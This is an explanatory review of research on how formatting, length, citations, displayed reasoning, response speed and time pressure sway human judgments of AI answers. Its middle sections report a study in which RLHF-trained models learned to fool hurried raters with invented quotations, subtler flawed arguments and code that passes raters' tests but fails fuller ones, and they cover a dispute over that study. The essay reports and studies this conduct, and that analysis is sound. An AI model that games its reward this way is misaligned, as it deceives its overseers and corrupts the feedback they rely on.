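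We can't tell from these votes whether raters were misled. Bold text may win votes that the content doesn't deserve, or the models that write better answers may also format them more. Zilinskas and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). But those ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation would also appear if formatting itself had raised the ratings.

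Formatting can also help the reader. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average and made the material feel less demanding. A visitor who votes for a well-organised answer may have understood it better. As with clarity, being easier to understand is a good reason to prefer an answer but not evidence that it is true.

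Length has a similar defence, because a longer answer may cover more of the question. Someone who asks what to pack for a week in Iceland in March is better served by a list of fifteen items than by a list of four. If visitors value length for this reason, extra words should matter most when answers are short. The votes fit this prediction. Among the shorter answers, being one standard deviation longer went with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3 percent among the longer ones. But the same pattern might appear if people are merely impressed by length, since a second paragraph is more noticeable than a tenth.

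*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where people compare models that search the web. Longer answers won more often there too, but the advantage was less than half as large when people wanted to look up a single fact. This suggests that people take some account of how long an answer needs to be.

However, a more complete answer is also more likely to contain an error. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims is then entirely right 77 percent of the time, and one with 15 claims only 46 percent of the time. The longer answer tells the reader more true things, so a rater asked which answer is more useful might reasonably choose it, but a rater asked whether an answer is free of errors should be more suspicious of it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised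 people's confidence but not their ability to tell right from wrong, which suggests that raters do not become more suspicious of longer answers when checking for errors.

An answer can also be long because it elaborates on one point rather than covering more of the question. Answer B restates and illustrates a single mistake, so the sentences after its first add no coverage. Readers can't tell from a word count whether a long answer covers more or only elaborates.

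### A ranking with the presentation taken out

If presentation only misled voters, a ranking that corrects for it should be closer to the models' real abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by adjusting for all the features, which moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43.

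They then compared the rankings with tests that do not depend on votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the 38 models with a score, the correlation between the index ranking and the vote ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests that covered enough models, although each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

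This is mild evidence that presentation carries some information about ability, or at least that removing its effect does not make the ranking more accurate. The test is weak because some comparisons rest on only ten models. The 38 models also exclude GPT-5.3, which rises from 47th to first on the live site when visitors switch on its correction for style. The benchmarks measure things like mathematics and programming, which make up a small part of what visitors ask. Even if better models format more, a rater comparing two answers may still choose the wrong one because it has more headings. Only an experiment that varies the layout of identical text can show how often that happens.

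### Citations that do not support the text

A citation suggests that work went into an answer and that the claim can be checked. Readers can learn a good deal about the answer by checking the citation, but they can also take its presence as a good sign without checking it.

Miroyan and colleagues also studied citations, using over 12,000 votes collected on their site, Search Arena, in seven weeks of 2025. Answers with more citations won more often. To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, they had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and judge whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

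Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29, and a coefficient of 0.29 means that an answer's odds of winning rise by about a third for each step on the study's standardised scale. Contradicting citations made no significant difference. The researchers found that the irrelevant citations often led to a loosely related page, or to one from which the model had drawn a conclusion that the page did not quite state. Such mismatches are hard to see without reading the page. Answers to simple factual questions had 5.7 citations on average and most other kinds had more, so checking them all would take several minutes.

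Answers that cited Wikipedia got slightly fewer votes, while answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media got slightly more. Miroyan and colleagues read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suspected that its articles were too broad for the question or too old for a recent event. If so, people do pay some attention to what a citation links to.

Researchers responded differently on *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Most of its early voters came from a group of 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. Voters favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavored those with citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search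 Arena), and length mattered less than half as much as it did there.

The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. Scientists consider it a serious fault when a citation contradicts its claim, so a few such cases could produce a negative coefficient even if the researchers did not mind the irrelevant ones.

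### Why researchers might prefer fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with a formula from information theory:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different papers give a diversity of 3. If five go to one paper and the other three each go to a different one, the diversity falls to about 1.5.

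Answers whose sources were one standard deviation more diverse than their rival's were 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, and those with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 points less likely. This seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations in largely the same votes. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and content constant. If two answers draw on equally diverse sources, the one with more citations is probably citing the same papers again. Researchers may find that tedious or see it as a sign that the answer is based on too little reading.

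Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a separate collection with votes from people with doctoral training. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while more citations lowered it by 6.5 and citations that did not match the reference list lowered it by about 10. But length raised it by 21.4 points, much more than any feature of the citations, so scientific training does not remove the preference for longer answers. These 169 comparisons are the only independent evidence that Hou and colleagues add, because their other votes come from SciArena.

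### Expertise or the task

The obvious explanation for the difference between the two sites is that researchers know more. They can recognise the names of papers, may already know what a paper found, and have learned to distrust a reference that does not fit. Their judgments also seem fairly stable. When a second researcher from a similar field repeated 400 of the SciArena votes, the second vote matched the first 82 percent of the time. On Search Arena, three experts who reviewed 100 votes agreed with the visitor 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Search Arena figure understates the visitors' reliability because only they knew exactly what they wanted from the answer.

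The task could explain the difference just as well. Someone who asks what the literature says about a drug needs the citations as much as the text, so a wrong citation makes the answer wrong. On Search Arena, only about a fifth of the questions were requests for a specific fact, and many visitors wanted recommendations, analysis or help with writing. A person planning a trip may welcome a link to a related page even if it doesn't support the sentence beside it. In that case, voting for the answer with the irrelevant citation isn't a mistake.

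Unlike Search Arena, SciArena also gave both models the same 30 passages to draw on and removed headings, bold text and bullet points from their answers, which left voters with fewer other signs of effort.

None of these studies had researchers and members of the public judge the same answers, so they cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. They also did not record whether voters opened the cited pages. Researchers who favour well-supported answers may have checked the sources, or they may have noticed that an answer with poor citations was also confused in other ways. The evidence does show that an attractive but empty citation can win votes from the public, and that this is not inevitable.

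### Reasoning on display

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, a chain of intermediate text, before they answer. This usually makes the answers more accurate. Some products also show users the trace or a summary of it, which can look like the working of a careful expert. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that whether the trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is.

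Palod and colleagues tested what people do with such traces when they cannot check the answer. The participants were high school graduates who had studied mathematics and science but would struggle with the problems, which came from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight of a model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation written afterwards to argue that the answer was right, or an explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

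| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more of the wrong ones, so they distinguished the two somewhat better. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. By the researchers' own measure, false trust was worst among people who saw only the answer. Only an explanation arguing for the answer raised the share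 of wrong answers accepted, by less than 4 points.

The better-supported concern is that the traces did little to help people spot errors. People who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against an answer gave the lowest false positive rate, 46.9 percent. That was 7 points below the group that saw nothing, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the difference could easily be chance.

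Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they did not, those figures were 36 and 67 percent. They seem to have taken a convincing trace as a sign that the answer was right and a confusing one as a sign that it was wrong, and the second sign was more useful. They found the traces helpful 57 percent of the time and the explanations in favour helpful 83 percent of the time, even though a different model had written the latter after the answer was produced.

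### Reasoning and what the rater already knows

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examined whether visible reasoning makes people set aside knowledge that the AI lacks. The 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether candidates would be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both saw each candidate's education and experience scores. In the next 20, the participants also saw a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This score counted more than either of the others, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it.

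One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw a brief version of its reasoning, and a third saw a longer version that reached the same recommendation in three different ways. In the rounds with the extra score, the first group agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time, the second 81.3 percent and the third 81.7 percent. When participants received the extra score, accuracy rose by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 points with the long one.

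So visible reasoning led people to follow the AI in some cases where their own information was better. The effect is small, and participants still benefited from what they knew. When the AI had the same information as they did, seeing its reasoning also raised agreement, and Chen and colleagues report that this slightly improved accuracy because the AI used the two scores better than the participants did.

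The long version was no more persuasive than the brief one, contrary to what the 1984 experiment on the number of arguments would suggest. The participants had money at stake and may have focused on the content, which was the same recommendation argued three times. Seeing that the AI has reasoned at all may also be enough to persuade people. In either case, shortening a trace would not remove its influence on a rater.

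The result may apply to the humid-air question. A rater who vaguely remembers that humid air is lighter might be a little more likely to doubt that memory if Answer B came with a long, orderly derivation of why vapour adds weight. This is an extrapolation, since Chen and colleagues' participants had a precise score, and a vague memory is probably easier to give up.

### Waiting for an answer

People can also take a wait as a sign of effort. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton named this the "labor illusion" in 2011, after five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. On the travel site, people waited up to a minute for flight results. Some saw only a progress bar, while others saw which airline the site was currently searching. People valued the service more when they could see the work, and under some conditions they preferred waiting while the site showed its work to getting identical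 results at once. Buell and Norton traced the effect partly to reciprocity, because people felt the site had made an effort for them. The reasoning that chatbots display as they work is much like the travel site's list of airlines.

Waiting for an answer can improve people's impressions of a chatbot even when it doesn't show its reasoning. In a study led by New York University researchers, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as drafting text or weighing a decision. The researchers made it respond after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, according to NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer. Usefulness ratings were highest at about 9 seconds and fell at 20, when some participants became impatient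 and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Trust was high at every speed.

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, people took faster choices to be more confident. Efendić and colleagues found that people prefer fast predictions from machines. In one of their seven studies, 304 people imagined working in university admissions and received predictions of how well students would do, either from a colleague or from a statistical algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants judged a colleague's slow predictions more accurate than the fast ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions slightly less accurate. A study with sales forecasts gave the same result.

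Efendić and colleagues explain this by how hard the task seems. Participants took a long pause as a sign of effort, whether a person or an algorithm was predicting. They thought prediction was difficult for people but easy for algorithms, so effort suggested a better result only when it came from a person. Efendić and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated a decision more highly when the amount of thought behind it suited its difficulty.

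This can reconcile most of the findings. Drafting a text or advising on a decision seems to need thought, so a reply after 2 seconds may seem careless. Saying which of two countries has more people doesn't seem to need much thought, so a quick choice seems confident and a slow one hesitant. The researchers also asked about different things. Tan and colleagues asked about thoughtfulness and usefulness, while Colombatto and Fleming asked about confidence, and a fast answer can seem both confident and thoughtless. Only Efendić and colleagues asked how accurate the source was, and their participants read descriptions of delays instead of waiting through them.

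Comparison sites show a slow model next to a fast one. Efendić and colleagues found that people reacted to an algorithm's speed most reliably when they could compare fast predictions with slow ones, so speed may matter more on these sites than in a verdict task. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) quotes the designers of compar:IA, who expected that people may perceive faster answers as more fluent or reliable. If the effect of speed depends on the difficulty of the task, the designers are probably right about questions like the one about humid air, which seems like something a machine should know at once, but they may be wrong about a request to find the weak points in a long contract, where a visitor might well prefer the slower model.

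## Judging with little time to check

Checking a cited page or a chain of reasoning takes minutes, but a rater notices an answer's length, tone and layout just by reading it. A deadline therefore leaves less time for checking but hardly affects the use of these cues. In experiments outside AI rating, hurried people mostly miss more and rely more on advice, though the effects are uneven. In the best-known experiment on AI answers, raters with a few minutes per answer accepted far more wrong answers from models after RLHF than before it. The experiment had no group without a time limit, and other researchers have since disputed how its models were trained.

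### What a check costs

Suppose an answer makes 12 claims and each takes 45 seconds to look up. Checking them all would take 9 minutes, so a rater with a 3-minute limit can check only 4. If one claim is false and the rater picks claims at random, the chance of finding it is one in three. If two are false, the chance of missing both is 8/12 × 7/11, or about 42 percent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 58 percent.

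These figures are optimistic because they ignore reading time. Reading a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That leaves time for 2 checks, and the chance of finding a single false claim falls to one in six. Reading two such answers for a pairwise comparison takes two and a half minutes, and the remaining 30 seconds are too short for even one check.

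A sensible rater starts with the claims that look doubtful rather than picking at random. Suppose three of the 12 claims are hedged and the false claim is among the other nine. After checking the three hedged claims, the rater has one check left and a one in nine chance of using it on the false claim.

A few successful checks are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose half of all answers contain one false claim and the other half contain none. Before checking anything, the rater should put the chance of an error at 50 percent. After four claims have turned out to be true, the chance is still 40 percent.

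When checking takes this long, relying on cues can be reasonable. Suppose the rater accepts every answer in which they find no error. With no checks, half of the verdicts are right, and each 45-second check adds about 4 percentage points. A cue that gives the right verdict 60 percent of the time adds 10 points, as much as the first two or three checks, and takes no time. But without feedback, the rater can't tell whether the cue is that accurate.

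Thorough checking often takes much longer than this example assumes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared each answer with the accepted human one and consulted documentation and tutorials. The work took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer, though this seems to include time spent agreeing on how to label errors.

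Rejecting an answer can also take more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Nobody had a tight deadline, so the extra work was enough to make people more accepting. The same may happen to raters who have to write a justification only when they mark an answer as incorrect.

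### What people do against a deadline

In 1988, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used a computer simulation to compare ways of choosing between options. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two numbers. Weighing all the information was the most accurate method when there was time to finish. When a time limit cut this method short, several shortcuts did better. In experiments, people adapted to time pressure much as the simulation suggested they should, for example by working faster and focusing on the most important information.

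Raters are less able to adapt in this way. Participants in those experiments could access any relevant number almost immediately, so working faster let them use more of the information. A rater who reads the humid-air answers faster will still be missing the fact about gas volumes, and looking it up takes about as long for a hurried rater as for anyone else.

Deadlines also change how people reason about information they already have. In 2005, Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. People who had to answer quickly relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed.

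Time pressure increases some kinds of error more than others. In the luggage screening experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points when the image contained a target and by 4.0 points when it did not, so hurried people mostly missed targets. If raters looking for mistakes behave the same way, a deadline should make them accept wrong answers more often, with a smaller increase in how often they reject correct ones. Searching an image is quite different from judging a text, though, because the screener needs no outside knowledge once the target is in view.

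### Advice under a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had several symptoms and its own set of rules, and participants had to work out which medicine the rules called for. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but poorer one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

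Some participants saw a timer that gave them 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange, then red, but they could continue after it ran out. A second clock showed how much of the session was left. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of poorer and wrong recommendations that participants adopted, which is close to a false positive rate.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's advice before deciding, overreliance was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). People also kept up much of their pace after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

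The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked either always with timers or always without them. This time, people who saw the AI's advice first overrelied on it significantly more with timers (p = 0.008), accepting more of its errors. Under time pressure, they also overrelied on it more than people who made their own decision before seeing it. Yet these two groups were about equally accurate overall, probably because the AI's advice was usually good and following it quickly also had benefits.

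Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and others in which time pressure could raise or lower reliance on AI advice, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a simulated facial recognition system more often under the tightest time limit, and its help improved their accuracy most then. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Even with its help, people were less accurate than the system alone.

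Relying more on the system helped in that task because the system was better than the people using it. But raters are there to find the cases where the AI is wrong, and going along with it more often defeats that purpose, no matter how good it is on average.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had raters with little time judge answers from language models before and after RLHF. The researchers used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently.

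In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct option. The raters saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At an ordinary pace, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage in 3 minutes. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

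Wen and colleagues selected their raters carefully. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a training round that removed people who just agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Reading raters earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each incorrect one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

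The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers expected this to imitate human judgment fairly well, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's.

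In all three cases, training raised the share of answers that raters approved but barely improved correctness. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points, and the other measures before and after RLHF. The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
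|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the language model was trained with the reward model based on untimed judgments, raters gave the wrong verdict 58.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. They were often confident, and in the reading task they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF than before it.

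Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the setting, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Raters also did not try less hard. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the other models had learned to exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward.

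### How the wrong answers got through

The raters' reasons for their verdicts help explain what had changed. Models made up evidence before and after training, but more convincingly after. When asked whether free access to research journals would benefit publishers, the trained model backed the wrong option with an invented passage full of economic statistics, which one rater cited as a reason to agree. To expose an invented quotation, a rater has to search the source text and fail to find it, which takes longer than reading the quotation.

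Before training, a model's argument for a wrong option sometimes contradicted itself, for instance by arguing first for one option and then for the other. Raters could spot this without knowing anything about the passage. After training, these arguments still contained faulty reasoning about causes, but they were more consistent and the faults were subtler.

Something similar happened with the programs. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, yet often failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic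 and fewer separate, named parts, so raters relied less on following the code and more on running tests. These programs also had fewer of the common mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These changes can all be described as making answers slower to check. Training removed the mistakes that raters could find quickly and left those that take longer to find, while the time limit stayed the same. In the example of 12 claims, if each check took 90 seconds instead of 45, a rater could make only 2 checks in 3 minutes, and the chance of finding a single false claim would fall from one in three to one in six.

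The experiment does not show how much the time limits contributed to raters' mistakes. The limits were the same before and after RLHF, so the rise in false positives came from the change in the answers. Wen and colleagues had no untimed group, so they could not tell whether raters with half an hour would have caught the errors. Hurried training data cannot be the whole explanation, because wrong verdicts rose most with a reward model trained on untimed judgments. The correct options in the reading task came from people without a time limit, which suggests that readers with enough time can settle such questions. But those people worked from the passage and pooled their answers, while each rater judged a persuasive argument alone.

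### A dispute over the training

Other researchers have questioned whether ordinary RLHF would produce such misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages in the reading task so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it cannot learn to answer correctly from the passage.

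Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the answering model and the reward model the full passages, and switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with about 50 percent throughout the original experiment. When they reran the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they used the newer model with the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance instead. So the original result seems to have depended on the choice of model and other details as well as on the missing text.

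The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another reason the programs were hard to read, apart from any tendency to learn what raters miss.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This fairly describes their own raters, who could read only part of each passage. But a rater who reads a fifth of a passage and can search for the relevant part has more information than a reward model that is given none of it. Withholding most of the passage from the answering model is harder to defend, since a developer who wanted correct answers would supply the text.

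The critique has less bearing on how well people judge. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Whatever made the models so persuasive, raters with three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers the models gave after training. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that raters with little time can badly misjudge persuasive wrong answers, but weak evidence about how often standard training produces such answers. The models were also small and are now old.

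### What programmers missed in ChatGPT's answers

Kabir and colleagues studied hurried judgments of answers that no researcher had tried to make persuasive. They asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. Each programmer had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. On average they got through about five questions, or ten answers, which works out at two minutes per answer. The researchers had spent about 25 minutes per answer when they labelled answers themselves.

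The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39 percent of the time. Still, they preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time, and on a scale from 1 to 5 they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77 percent of cases. ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5 percent of all the questions, so 77 percent is only somewhat higher than it would be if correctness had played no part in those choices. With so few people, the difference may be chance.

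Kabir and colleagues interviewed the programmers about why they had missed errors. Seven of the 12 mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it resembled a human writer. These are the cues that research on fluency, confidence and effort would predict. But people are often unaware of having used a shortcut, so the reasons they gave after learning of the mistake may be partly guesswork. For example, how well the programmers said they knew a topic had no significant relation to whether they missed errors in it, though with 12 people the study could have detected only a strong one.

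The programmers' methods fit the idea that the effort a check takes matters. Ten of them read the answers looking for logical flaws, which takes only the text. Seven also searched for unfamiliar terms, and four compared the two answers to see which made more sense. All of them ran code from at least one answer. They tended to miss errors they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation.

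As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, everyone worked under the same time limit, so the 39 percent does not isolate the deadline's effect. ChatGPT was also running on GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The mistakes that remain may well be harder to find, so people may not be any better at catching them.

### Whether fast raters judge worse

Records of how long raters take give little support to the simple rule that faster raters judge worse, which one might expect if checking takes time.

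Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. As the work went on, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The students spent no longer on tweets they agreed on than on tweets they disagreed on.

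Agreement was much more closely related to when the students worked. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that the students spread their work out as coursework and exams built up. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though. Judging the mood of a tweet in one's own language also doesn't involve looking anything up, so working faster may do little harm.

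In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. Depending on the student, the median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Each pair contained 800 to 1,200 words, so the fastest student must have read at 440 words a minute or more, even if answering the six questions about each pair took no time. That student was probably skimming at least some of the stories. The students agreed with one another on 53.8 percent of judgments, barely more often than chance. Haste is probably not the main reason, because leaving out any one student made little difference to the results, and an earlier study that used the same criteria found good agreement on stories that differed more obviously in quality.

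The times in these studies vary mainly with the material that people had to judge.

| Study | What each person judged | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | The sentiment of one tweet | Median of about 20 seconds, later under 9 |
| Kabir and colleagues | One answer to a programming question | About 2 minutes on average |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Two short stories | Median of 1.8 to 7 minutes, depending on the reader |
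| Wen and colleagues | An argument about a long passage | All of the 3 minutes allowed |
| Wen and colleagues | One program | About 9 of the 10 minutes allowed |

People can even spend more time and judge less accurately. The programming raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent longer on the trained model's programs but judged them less accurately, because the errors were harder to find. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without AI advice took about 63 seconds per alien without timers and 41 with them, but were equally accurate. Everything they needed was on the screen, and practice during the session may have offset any harm from hurrying.

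An organiser can use time logs alone to identify raters who cannot have read the answers, such as someone who spends 20 seconds on 600 words. Longer times are hard to interpret. A rater who takes two minutes may know the subject well enough to see a mistake at once, while one who takes six may have been rereading a convincing argument.

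## How to test which features of an answer drive the ratings

Answer B on humid air is longer than Answer A, sounds more confident, uses plainer words and matches what many people already believe, so a vote for it does not show why the rater chose it. Asking the raters helps only a little, because people are often unaware of the cues they used. An organiser can learn more by changing one cue and comparing the ratings, by including answers known to be right or wrong, or by analysing votes that people have already cast. These methods work for cues that someone has thought to test, but researchers disagree about how much they miss once developers train a model on the ratings.

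### Matched answers

In a matched test, the organiser keeps an answer's content the same, changes one cue and compares the ratings. To test the hedges in Answer A, the organiser can delete "I think" and change "should go down" to "goes down". A random half of the raters scores the original, and the other half scores the edited version. Because the raters are split at random, a large enough difference in average scores must come from the wording. Hedges may matter more on some topics than on others, so the test needs many questions.

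Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran tests of this kind on automated judges instead of people. For each kind of formatting, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the formatting removed. A judge that ignored formatting should have picked the formatted version about half the time, and results between 43 and 57 percent could easily be chance. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time. One reward model picked bold text 98 percent of the time but showed no preference for or against lists (50.5 percent), and another picked the version with emoji only 15 percent of the time.

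Showing both versions to the same judge works less well when the judge is a person. Someone who sees two answers that differ only in bold text may guess what is being tested, so it is safer to show each person one version.

Anyone can remove bold text without changing the words, but making an answer sound more confident or warmer means rewriting it. A language model can do this quickly, but it may also correct typos or change the length, and the measured effect of the tone then includes the effects of those changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by having the model rewrite each answer twice. Suppose a confident answer with typos scores 6.0. The model rewrites it with hedges, which lowers the score by 0.5, and also corrects the typos, which raises it by 0.4, so the new version scores 5.9. Comparing this with the original suggests that a confident tone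 adds only 0.1 points. The model then rewrites the hedged version to sound confident again, leaving the typos corrected, and this version scores 6.4. The true effect of the tone is the difference between the two rewritten versions, 0.5 points.

The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whatever the tone. Typos may well meet these conditions, but hedging probably does not. A rewriter is likely to add words when it adds hedges and cut words when it removes them, so the difference in length remains after the second rewrite. Reber and colleagues also tested their method on reward models, not human raters. They estimate the effects of adding and removing a cue separately, because the two can differ.

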